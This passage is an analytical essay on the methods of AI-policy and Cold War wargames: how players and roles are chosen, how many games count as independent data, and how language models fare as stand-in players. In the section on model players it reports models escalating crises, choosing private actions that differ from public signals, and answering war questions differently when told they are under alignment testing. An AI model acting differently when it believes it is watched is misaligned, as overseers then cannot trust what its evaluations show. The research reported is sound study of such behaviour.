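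The only direct test of how well players represent their roles is to compare their choices with actual decisions. An organiser could begin a session with a few recent decisions by the government or company concerned, disguised as Green disguised his conflicts, and count how many the player gets right. Four decisions would be too few to judge one player, since someone guessing among three options each time would get at least three right about 11% of the time, but results from many sessions would show which roles people play badly. The person playing the AI could take a similar test by predicting what a current model will do in a given situation, and the organisers could then run the model a hundred times to check the prediction.

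No such record exists for the decisions that matter most in these games, such as whether to deploy RTAI. For judgements of this kind, Heuer advises finding the assumptions that the conclusion depends on and trying to disprove them. The facilitator could replay the last turn with somebody else playing China's president and see whether the ending changes.

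## Who takes part and how roles are assigned

Before a game begins, an organiser decides whom to invite, how to assign roles, and which roles exist. Each choice might change how the game ends, and different choices can lead to the same ending. Suppose ten AI safety researchers play Intelligence Rising, pick their own teams, and end with a Chinese government that builds RTAI very carefully. Everyone in the room may have been careful, or the most careful person may have asked to play China. The Chinese team may also have taken its time because nobody played the generals or provincial leaders who might have told it to hurry.

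### The players so far

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the fullest account of who has played AI games, sorting their 43 games by the kind of group that played.

| Kind of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| Training programmes outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
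| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

All five conferences belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people work on risks from AI. Other groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth. Twenty-one games were for groups in the UK, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The remaining eight were fully remote. The facilitators say their players tended to be younger, better educated and more affluent, and to come from Europe and North America.

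At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least 10 of these games, more than half the players already did such work. In another 15, more than half were training for it, and in 14 more, at least a couple of players did one or the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise makes the players' actions more realistic. But they counted only people who know about AI, who may not know how a Chinese ministry or the Pentagon makes decisions.

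The designers hope to reach decision-makers, but 19 of the 43 games were for university courses, training programmes or student groups. The list of clients has no category for governments, though some officials may have played in a think tank's game or in one of the three "other" games.

Of the 38 games held outside conferences, 21 were paid workshops and 17 were free. The paper's text gives 22 paid workshops, which would make 39 games, but the appendix to the journal version lists one of the 22 as taking place at an American conference in March 2023.

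The facilitators noticed that over the four years, later groups knew more about AI risk and played their roles more confidently, and that this moved the games towards the harder problems of racing and coordination. A pattern that appears mainly in later games may therefore reflect better-informed players. China's invasions of Taiwan in the more recent games might be an example, since a player has to know where the world's chips come from to think of invading.

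RAND draws on people closer to government. Shenk and colleagues report that its ten games about AI-made viruses involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. Shamir and colleagues had 15 to 20 senior officials in each session of the European exercises. The 26 economic games had a wider mix of players from Asia, Europe and the United States, including former officials, leaders from business and civil society, think tank staff and AI policy specialists, according to Shenk and colleagues. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) lists former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND's own researchers among the players in the seven games about societal warfare.

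RAND's summaries of the economic and societal warfare games don't give the number of players of each kind. Players in the societal warfare games struggled to make decisions in time for them to be useful. That result is worrying if most of them had sat in meetings where such decisions are made, but much less surprising if most were law students.

The AI Futures Project says its past players have included journalists, congressional staff, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It gives no numbers, so the share from each group is unclear.

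In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies worked through a simulated AI security incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). They included officials from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and the exercise dealt partly with how government and companies share information. Because OpenAI's own officials took part, the other participants did not have to guess how the company would handle a warning. But CISA did not disclose what the incident was, so outsiders can learn less from this exercise than from a game played by students and written up in detail.

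### Choosing a role, or getting one

Organisers can let players choose their roles, match roles to what people know, or draw lots. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the groups that played but don't say how each player ended up on their team.

When players choose their own roles, it is hard to separate the effect of a role from the effect of the kind of person who wants it. In the online game in which the treaty collapsed, the player who made China deceptive had asked for the role. If competitive people often ask to play China, China will be deceptive across a series of games even if the role itself doesn't encourage deception. The opposite can also happen, since many Western players feel uncomfortable playing China and would leave the role to whoever is most obliging.

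People can give a more informed portrayal of a role they already know, but they may learn less from playing it. A former White House official who plays the White House may defend the decisions made during their own time in office. They might learn more from playing Tencent, even though they would know less about it. Organizers therefore have good reason to assign unfamiliar roles in a teaching game, and to put the official in the White House if they want to find out what Washington would do.

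Assigning roles by lot removes the link between person and role only across many games. In a single game, the most aggressive participant can still be assigned to play China.

These choices matter less in RAND's games, because all the players are on the same side. But a committee of American officials has its own hierarchy, and a law student assigned to play secretary of defense may defer to a former official in a junior role.

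### Roles that nobody plays

Gruetzemacher and colleagues justify using four teams by noting that, in the early free-form games, actors that neither did AI research nor had power over it hardly mattered. The facilitators suggest that this may be true in reality too, because few companies and governments have real power over AI. They add that a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be prudent if someone could afford it.

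The early games can't show that these actors lack power in the real world. Players in the free-form games could attempt anything, so the facilitator decided how far an advocacy group or a small state got. A facilitator who thinks that only laboratories and great powers matter will rule that most moves by other actors fail. Players in minor roles may also have run out of ideas because they didn't know enough about what their actors could do.

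Chip supply is the clearest case of an actor without a leading laboratory having power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government controls their export. Suppose a Dutch team could halve every team's research dice by cutting off supplies. If a company advances when at least one die shows a 5 or 6, going from six dice to three lowers its chance of advancing each turn from 91% to 70%. A designer who left out the Dutch team would miss this effect, and one who included the team but gave it no such move would conclude that the Netherlands doesn't matter.

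Taiwan's omission is stranger, because computing power became highly contentious in most games and China's invasions targeted Taiwan's chip factories. Nobody played Taiwan, so the facilitator had to decide whether it would threaten to disable the factories, ask for American troops or make its own deal with Beijing.

For other actors, the designers are probably right. In Shamir and colleagues' exercises, governments without a leading laboratory found that they depended on what the AI developer told them. RAND's designers wrote that crisis in advance, but the officials who played it know what their own governments can do, so their view is more informative than a student's guess.

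Leaving out a role also changes the advice a game produces. RAND sets its exercises in the American Principals Committee, so no one plays an ally, a company or a state governor. Players in the societal warfare games still concluded that allies were essential and that mechanisms for working with them were underdeveloped, but no one was there to say what allies such as Germany or Japan would want in return.

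Designers can also split an actor into several roles. In the session that the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised, the American company has a leadership role and a safety-team role, while China is a single role. Players can therefore act out a disagreement about safety within the company, but China will tend to look more united, whatever the real country is like, unless the players on its team happen to disagree.

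### Do officials decide differently from students?

In a study published in 2006, political scientists gave students and military officers the same kind of counterterrorism decision. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. The officers were also more inclined to accept a good enough option than to look for the best one. The researchers concluded that experiments in which students play national security officials may give biased results, though students could reasonably stand in for the public.

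This is a large gap, and it matters for AI games. If students playing a government are readier to wait, their games will tend to show governments that act late. Intelligence Rising's designers gave companies a head start, so the sample can't be the main reason for that pattern, but it may have added to it. Students and officers also differ in age, training and choice of career, so the gap need not come from experience of real decisions. Officers don't make the final decisions either, and a president or finance minister may be more willing than an officer to do nothing.

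Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006 that players in experimental wargames were overconfident about their chances of success, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. On average, men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues publish no figures on how many of their players were men. Their finding that the runner-up often attacks the leader could therefore depend partly on who took part, especially if confident people are more likely to want to play a game about winning a race.

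In 2022 Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups responded more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. He traced many of the differences in their attitudes to basic differences in the groups' makeup rather than to expertise. Green's role-plays are consistent with this, since students forecast industrial and political disputes fairly well. But Green was comparing role-play with other forecasting methods and did not compare students with experienced negotiators.

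These studies suggest that students are acceptable players when a game is about how people react to a change in the situation, such as a rival pulling ahead. They are a poorer choice when the result depends on how ready a government is to act at all. Most reported results from the AI games are of this second kind, such as how often governments attack, regulate or wait.

### What experts and outsiders bring

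Experts know which actions are possible in a given role. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players on government teams often struggled to think of inventive or effective regulation, and they see this as a reason for governments to seek outside advice early. A simpler explanation is that few of the players had ever written a regulation. The facilitators also say that American teams very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national security, and suggest that companies had become too powerful by then. But some players may not have known the law well enough to use it, whereas a former official would probably have thought of it early.

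Experts notice when a move is impossible, so the facilitator does not have to rule on it. A former trade official could say how long a new export restriction takes to write, and a laboratory researcher could say whether a team can move all its staff to a new project in a week.

The argument for including outsiders is that AI experts, particularly those who meet at the same conferences, tend to agree about what is coming. They probably won't ask why every team wants RTAI, or why a company would keep funding research that earns little. An insurance manager might, because pricing risk involves asking who pays when something fails. Three facilitators of similar age, gender and academic background ran the games, so objections the players don't raise may never come up.

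Participants can change the game itself. The designers added a mechanism for modelling computing power because a participant asked for one, and this filled a gap in the game.

Mixing experts and outsiders at one table may combine the advantages of each, but the outsiders may defer to the experts. Organisers can reduce this by having everyone write down a move before the group talks. They can also give an outsider in each team the job of questioning its plans, since people don't need much confidence to object when they have been told to.

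### A design that separates the three choices

Researchers could use a short decision game to test how the choice of participants affects the results. They would recruit officials, people who work on AI safety, and people who manage large organisations with no link to AI, such as hospitals. Each person would decide alone, before any discussion, how to respond to the same written crisis. Half of each group, chosen at random, would play China and the other half the United States. The opponent's moves would follow a script, so that any difference between groups came from the players.

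When decisions are averaged over the two roles, about 40 people per group would probably be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between students and officers. Recruiting that many specialists is feasible, since Lamparth (2024) and five co-authors had 107 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare their behaviour with that of language models. Researchers should also record age, sex and profession, because Kertzer's result suggests these could explain a difference that seems to come from expertise.

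Organisers of ordinary games could measure the effect of choosing a role by asking players to write down which role they want, then assigning roles by lot. If players who asked for China and got it were more deceptive than players who got it without asking, then some of China's deceptiveness in earlier games came from the kind of people who wanted to play it. This would take almost no extra work.

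Testing whether the choice of teams affects how games end would take more games. Half the groups could play with the usual four teams and half with a fifth that controls the chip supply chain. The designers would have to write down beforehand what the fifth team can do and how much it would slow the others, because otherwise the facilitator's beliefs would again decide how much it matters. If the endings hardly differed even though the fifth team had real powers, the designers' case for using only a few teams would be much stronger. If the fifth team often stopped the race, the published patterns would describe a world in which nobody can cut off the chip supply.

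## Whether outcomes of repeated games can be treated as data

Forty-three games is a large number for this field. League and Dawson write that small runs with uncontrolled variables are the norm in wargaming and would be unacceptable in other sciences. But more games help only if someone kept good records and the games were reasonably independent of one another.

### From memories to findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had report forms for only 17 of their games, so they also collected what the three facilitators remembered. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, prepared a refresher document for each facilitator from the forms that person had filled in. Each facilitator then worked alone to answer three questions in bullet points. Saeri then led a session on Miro, an online whiteboard, where the facilitators saw all the answers as virtual sticky notes, sorted them into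 named clusters and added observations as they talked.

Writing alone first is good practice, because people who hear a colleague's answer tend to drift towards it. But the facilitators had been sharing lessons for four years by then, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They also designed the game and wrote the paper. One of the three questions they answered was which insights decision-makers need to hear, which encourages them to choose a message more than to count outcomes.

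A game that ended in nuclear war is easier to remember than one that ended in a dull treaty, so this method probably overstates how often dramatic events happened. It is a reasonable way to come up with hypotheses, but it can't support a figure such as "60% of games".

RAND's notes are better in this respect than a facilitator's memory, because a second analyst can reread them and disagree.

### Zero delays in 43 games

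The facilitators are firmest about the finding that no team put off deploying RTAI because of an imminent safety concern. If every game had a 7% chance of such a delay, 43 games in a row without one would happen less than one time in twenty, so the usual 95% upper limit is about 7%. The record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about one game in fourteen.

That calculation assumes the record is complete. If the facilitators forgot one delay, the limit rises to about 11%. If we count only the 17 games with forms, and assume that none of those forms mentions a delay, the limit rises to 16%. The facilitators also explicitly offered teams the option of waiting in almost every game, but not all, so the true number of chances to delay is a little below 43.

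Someone also has to decide what counts as a delay. In the collapsed-treaty game, the Chinese team spent years on validation, which a reader could classify as a delay for safety or as the ordinary caution of a winner. That choice matters a good deal when the total number of delays is zero.

The harder problem is that the games are probably not independent. Three people ran all of them, and one facilitator's games probably resemble one another because that person describes the final choice in a similar way each time. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of games by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of games per facilitator and r measures how alike one facilitator's games are, from 0 (no more alike than games run by different facilitators) to 1 (identical). With about 14 games each and an r of 0.25, the 43 games carry as much information as about 10 independent ones, and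 the upper limit rises to about 26%. With an r of 1, they would carry only as much as three, and the limit would be 63%.

Nobody can estimate r from these endings, since every game ended the same way. An r of 0.25 is only a guess, but a low figure is hard to defend because the groups of players overlapped and many players came from the same social circles. After all of these corrections, the results still support the claim that teams rarely delay in this game, but not the claim that they never do.

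Playing more games would give a more precise estimate, but only of what happens in the game. After 10,000 independent games without a delay, the upper limit on the chance of a delay would be 0.03%, but only for people who play with those slides and stop at the end of the afternoon. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, notes that China always wins a crisis game that opens with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position.

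### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing games with each other rather than with the real world. In an experimental wargame, they give many groups the same scenario, vary one condition, and randomly assign each group to a version. A facilitator's bias towards war will affect both versions, so it mostly cancels out when the researchers compare them.

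Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, wanted to know whether states respond less violently when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) describes a study in which national security professionals responded to the shooting down of an American military aircraft. He randomly told some groups that it was a drone and others that it had a crew, and kept the scenarios otherwise identical. According to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk he gave at Boston University, none of the drone teams proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team told that the aircraft had a crew chose to retaliate.

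In an article for War on the Rocks, Lin-Greenberg writes that experimental wargames on this scale are too small for statistical analysis and can only show trends. That is perhaps too cautious, given how cleanly his teams split. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of six teams were going to retaliate anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft group only one time in 20. With four of eight teams, it would happen one time in 70. The journal version of the study (2022) also checks the wargame findings with a survey experiment, which included many more people than the wargames could.

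A larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), used a game with 580 players to examine how cyber weapons affect the risk of nuclear war. One hypothesis was that a government unsure whether hackers had got into its nuclear command systems would be tempted to strike first. The games suggested that this fear creates no immediate incentive to do so. But people in a team decide together, so the study has fewer than 580 independent observations. If each team had five members, for example, there would be 116 decisions to divide among the versions of the scenario.

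*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes the same game as a three-hour session in which experts on nuclear and cyber matters form a national cabinet. The countries are fictional, partly because players tend to caricature real ones. The opponent follows a script, and nothing the players do in the first round changes the second. This keeps the data clean, but it removes the live adversary and gives the players less reason to care.

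Reddie and colleagues describe a "wargamer's trilemma": designers want a game that is useful for analysis, faithful to the real world and engaging to play, but improving one of these qualities usually harms another. Each extra option for players also increases the number of games researchers need to distinguish a pattern from chance.

Fictional countries don't fully solve the problem of caricature either. Some of the same researchers built SIGNAL, an online game for three players about nuclear escalation, partly to reach players anywhere and record their moves automatically. They found that players treated the large nation at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels. Players of an AI game with a "Country A" and a "Country B" would probably treat them as the United States and China.

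A deeper objection to control is that it can remove the reason for playing. If Schelling was right that a game is worth playing because it produces moves nobody would have listed, then a game with a fixed list of options and a scripted opponent is close to a questionnaire with a long briefing. This seems right about games meant for discovery, but it doesn't follow that open games can also supply frequencies. Researchers can use open games and controlled methods in turn. In Island Intercept, one of the games Reddie and colleagues discuss, live teams play the United States and China with cards and dice, and the designers use repeated play to gather material for a later survey experiment.

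RAND could easily try this with AI, since its games already have a common script and no live opponent. Its analysts could randomly assign groups to briefings that give either a 30% or a 70% chance that China was responsible for the cyberattack, then compare the groups' recommendations. Intelligence Rising would need more work, because its four teams react to one another and a small early change can greatly change how the game unfolds.

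### Language models as players

Most of these difficulties arise because getting people into a room takes time and money. A language model can play a crisis game in minutes for very little money, so researchers can run thousands of games. Neither the idea of replacing players with computers nor doubt about it is new. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites Brewer and Blair's 1979 warning that computer simulations of crisis decisions could mislead policymakers. It also cites later work by Emery, who found that computer-assisted wargames led to more rational play but also more use of nuclear weapons.

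Rivera and five co-authors (2024) ran one of the first such studies with language models. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they report that five off-the-shelf models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest. It also does not show whether people would have done the same.

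Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) addressed that question in *Human vs. Machine*. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president in a fictional confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. An earlier version covered only the first 107 experts. They varied how accurate a new AI weapon was, how well its crew had trained, and whether China seemed to want escalation. They then ran 80 games for each setting in which language models simulated teams with similar backgrounds.

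The game had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models did worse. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is more likely with only 48 human teams, about six for each version of the scenario. Where the models differed from the experts, they were sometimes more aggressive. When a model wrote out the team's discussion, its imaginary players hardly ever argued, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

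If that held generally, models would be poorly suited to playing specific people, such as China's president. Later evidence is more mixed. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-nano descriptions of an executive's appetite for risk in a simple game about AI development. When the model was in the lead, it took the unsafe option 6% of the time under cautious descriptions and 63% under bold ones. A description can therefore greatly change how a model plays a game with two choices, but this doesn't show that the model plays the described person accurately.

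Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is the best known of the recent studies. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through crises in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had taken it. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. No model withdrew or gave way to its opponent's demands.

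The games left a detailed record, but there were few of them. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. It won six and lost six against the other models, so these figures come from four open-ended games and eight with a deadline. Three of the four open-ended games were against Claude Sonnet 4, which won every open-ended game it played against another model. The crises also differed. GPT-5.2 may well become more dangerous under a deadline, but these games don't show whether the deadline, the opponent or the story made the difference. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, and no people played his game.

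### A race with 341 people in it

Pham and colleagues come closer to the subject of the AI games, because they copied a race that people had already played. In each round, each of two companies secretly chooses either safe development, which moves it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps and pays more. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends unpredictably. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but it may then lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often it chose unsafe development. Under the harshest setting, a winner that chose it half the time has a 45% chance of losing everything.

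*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026), the version with human players, is unusual in this field because the researchers registered their hypotheses publicly, in May 2024. They predicted that people would play more safely when the risk of losing everything was higher. According to Pham and colleagues, the registered comparison between the two higher levels of risk showed no clear difference. Later exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's last move, the player's own first move, and whether the player was ahead or behind. The title's finding therefore seems to be exploratory, and researchers should replicate it before citing it in support of the pattern in which a runner-up attacks the leader.

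People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average but was a poor substitute for human players. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, Claude Opus 5 used only two, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none. People responded mostly to their opponent's last move, while most of the models followed other cues.

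The researchers also checked whether a model understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new position after a move only 22% of the time, yet it still produced legal moves that looked sensible. Human players can have the same problem. Anyone counting open research projects in the collapsed-treaty game would have recorded the Alphabet player's confusion about secret actions as a strategy.

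### Thousands of runs, few independent ones

Large numbers of model runs can make results look more precise than they are, for much the same reason as the 43 games. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, in 32 situations. He asked each question ten times with and ten times without a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, which produced 12,800 answers. Because a model's answers resemble one another, he calculated his margins of error as if he had 20 observations, one per model.

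The effect was large enough to remain clear despite this. The extra sentence lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and every model became less willing. Without the sentence, the chance of success appeared to be the strongest influence for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties appeared to be the strongest for 12. A researcher who tells a model that it is in a wargame or a safety test may therefore be measuring the effect of telling it so.

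| Study | Largest number in it | Closer to the independent number |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 43 games | Somewhere between 3 and 43 |
| Lamparth and colleagues, human players | 214 experts | 48 teams |
| Payne | 329 turns | 21 games among three models |
| Chupilkin | 12,800 answers | 20 models |

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a bargaining game over Greenland, has an even larger gap because no people played the same game. Eight models played 3,604 games and took 108,120 actions, and the study names a matched human group as the strongest next check. The problem may be growing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews evidence that models become more predictable as they become more capable. If a model always answers a given prompt in the same way, repeated runs add no information.

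Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the situation being simulated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered a model's decisions, and other work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A human cabinet's decision about whether to go to war probably depends less on the language it works in.

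Cheap runs also make it easy to keep trying settings until something interesting turns up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that this problem is worse than in research on people, because there are so many combinations of prompt, model and settings, and each costs almost nothing to try. If a researcher tests 20 settings with no real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The remedy is to publish the hypothesis and the settings before running the experiment, as Domingos and Han did with their hypotheses.

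For now, language models seem more useful working with people than replacing them. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that finds technology for American intelligence agencies, have worked together on Snow Globe, a system in which language models play open-ended wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), written by the project's staff, describes games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters, as a way to study how analysts and AI work together. In a game about AI, a model could play roles that usually stay empty, such as ASML or the government of Taiwan. Designers could also use models to test a new rule hundreds of times and catch obvious faults before inviting players.

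### What a run should leave behind

Before anyone can treat a run as data, a person who wasn't there needs to be able to check what happened and count it in the same way. For a game with human players, that means recording at least:

- the version of the rules and the opening scenario, with any changes made on the day
- who played which role, how they came to have it, whether they had played before, and who facilitated
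- each team's orders in its own words, saved before the ruling
- every ruling, with the dice roll and the facilitator's reason
- every occasion on which a team could have done the thing under study, such as delaying deployment, and what it did
- how the game ended, including games that broke off early

The Intelligence Rising forms seem to lack the fifth item, which would have settled most of the doubts about the 43 games. Facilitators who rank themes on a form record that treaties or espionage were prominent, but not how many times a team declined a chance to sign a treaty or spy.

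With language models, researchers can save much more. Chupilkin stored the time, the exact model and provider, a fingerprint of the prompt, and the raw reply for every answer. These records matter because companies can change a model without notice. Pham and colleagues kept every prompt, reply, retry and random seed. If a reply didn't follow the required format, the program substituted a move, and they marked the whole race as contaminated because that move would have affected every later round.

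Organisers of Intelligence Rising could record a fair part of each game with almost no extra work by saving a copy of the shared slides after each turn, since players already write their orders and read their scores there. Recording the reasons for rulings is harder and would need a second person at the table, because the facilitator is busy working out what happens in the game's next two years.

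## Cold War crisis games and their influence on nuclear strategy

Most AI games are too recent for anyone to know what they changed. Cold War crisis games, in which small teams played governments in a developing confrontation, are old enough for historians to study their influence. Archives have released reports and players' letters, so historians can compare what happened in the games with what players said they learned and what governments later did.

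### Two games with one name

In 1954 mathematicians at RAND built a game about the superpower rivalry. Their colleagues in the social science division thought its design ridiculous and began playing their own version in February 1955. Both groups called theirs the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs the two games from RAND's archives.

The mathematicians hoped to test strategies scientifically. They gave countries simple economies with five commodities and fixed the effects of weapons in a table. For example, a country lost half its capital and 30% of its population in a first hydrogen bomb attack. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described the player as "something like an analogue computer" that receives stimuli and produces decisions. The social scientists, among them Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer, thought that culture, psychology and political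 judgement mattered most, so they let the players decide nearly everything.

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Shared control of 19 countries | Specialists and diplomats acting as governments |
| Moves | Fixed types, such as trade, alliances, sabotage and war | Anything the referees thought feasible |
| Information | Players could see one another's boards | Secret orders, which referees could leak |
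| Length | Two weeks | A few days to four weeks |
| Nuclear weapons | Used several times | Never used |

In one of the mathematicians' rounds, the United States and the Soviet Union attacked each other with hydrogen bombs early on, and the player running an invented Middle East then occupied both. The final round ended in atomic war after about two years of game time.

The social scientists played four rounds. Three American diplomats joined RAND's staff for the last one, in April 1956, and the 13 team members spent almost all their working time on it for a month. The Soviet team modernised its forces while following an outwardly peaceful foreign policy. NATO governments in the game became unwilling to spend heavily on defence, and the unstable French government exasperated the American team. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths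 of important people.

W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious in the games as the leaders they had criticised, and that they judged real foreign policy decisions differently afterwards. In a later version of the game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a student who was a staunch Democrat said he sympathised for the first time with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

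Emery attributes the difference to realism, which he says engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral judgement, even though nobody argued in moral terms. He thinks self-interest alone can't explain the difference, because it should have restrained the mathematicians' players too. But the two games differed in almost every respect, so it is hard to isolate the effect of realism. Emery also acknowledges that the mathematicians' players may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been testing its limits. The referees probably mattered as well. They could reject a move that did not fit a government's past decisions, and would likely have rejected an unprovoked hydrogen bomb attack.

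*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) claims that political games are useful for education, for finding research problems, and for testing a strategy before it is used in practice. The last claim goes further than Goldhamer's original plan, which said the games were not meant to be a quick and effective test of Cold War strategies.

The method spread quickly. By 1958 the State Department was considering it for training because a diplomat who had played was so impressed. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the MIT games, told the Army War College in a 1959 lecture, *Political Gaming*, that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games, though military schools were already experimenting with them. At RAND, however, the social scientists had little influence, and the mathematical approach to deterrence came to dominate.

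### Players who held back

Thomas Schelling ran his Berlin games in September 1961, during the real crisis over the city. Kennedy administration officials played the American and Soviet sides, and the players were surprisingly reluctant to start a war. Schelling had also sent the White House written advice on Berlin that summer, so any particular decision is hard to trace to the games.

The same reluctance appears in a larger set of games. Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) uses declassified records to examine why players avoided nuclear weapons. According to Emery, the study covers 26 games played between 1958 and 1972, in the series that Bloomfield began on RAND's model. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. They held back even against opponents who had no nuclear weapons, and even when a nuclear strike would have helped them militarily.

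Pauly attributes players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons partly to fear of retaliation. Players also worried about their reputation with allies, the public and their peers, or thought conventional weapons would work better. Very few said using nuclear weapons would be immoral. Senior officials and strategists were more reluctant than other players. When players did use nuclear weapons, American troops were facing a serious defeat, and the players regretted it afterwards.

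Two games in 26 is about 8%, but with so few games the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. Even that range assumes the games were independent of each other, which is unlikely in a series from one university. The players seem to have taken the exercise seriously, since 50 of 77 participants in the MIT games described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". If Rubel is right that people are more aggressive in games than in life, real officials might be even more cautious.

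Players of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, never held back from deploying RTAI out of concern for safety. The two results are compatible because a Cold War player who did not use nuclear weapons kept a bad but familiar world, while a team that delays deployment at the end of Intelligence Rising may let a rival win.

### Levine against Schelling

In 1964 Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in a series of drafts sent through RAND's internal mail (*Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007 blog post). Levine argued that the games mislead, and Schelling defended them. Levine had taken part in RAND's crisis games himself, as had Daniel Ellsberg, according to the acknowledgments in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964).

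The two RAND games show why a critic might worry that players cannot tell from play alone how much a game's design affected the outcome. An official who had played only the mathematicians' version could have concluded that superpower rivalry normally leads to nuclear war, while one who had played only the social scientists' version might have trusted caution to prevent it.

Schelling's argument from imagination doesn't really answer this worry, because it is about which moves are possible, not how likely they are. This limitation matters a great deal if the player goes straight back to making policy, though it may not matter much if somebody studies the moves afterwards.

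In the same year, Averch and Lavin compared the decisions and escalation in three games they had run with those in real crises. They judged the cost of such games moderate compared with other research methods, and thought the games could help military planners anticipate what decision-makers would need. RAND now has a similar aim for its Infinite Potential games.

Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* because he thought the issues were still relevant. He joked in the subtitle that it was all "déjà vu". The old office argument needed so little updating that it seems few people had tested either side's claims in the meantime.

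### SIGMA and the war in Vietnam

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran ten SIGMA games between 1962 and 1967, the first about Laos and most of the later ones about Vietnam. Each took almost 1,000 hours of work. Two took place in the spring and autumn of 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson was deciding how deeply to enter the war.

Jacob Ganz explained the format of the games in *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel. In the spring game, one team represented the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist forces in the South), and a third China. Teams submitted their military and political moves in writing, and a control team of experts judged the results and wrote the next scenario. The organisers dropped the China team in the autumn. Players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Curtis LeMay,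 who led the air force; John McCone, the director of the CIA; and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The American team relied on bombing, and North Vietnam kept fighting. Ganz lists several forecasts that came close to what happened:

| | In the games | In reality |
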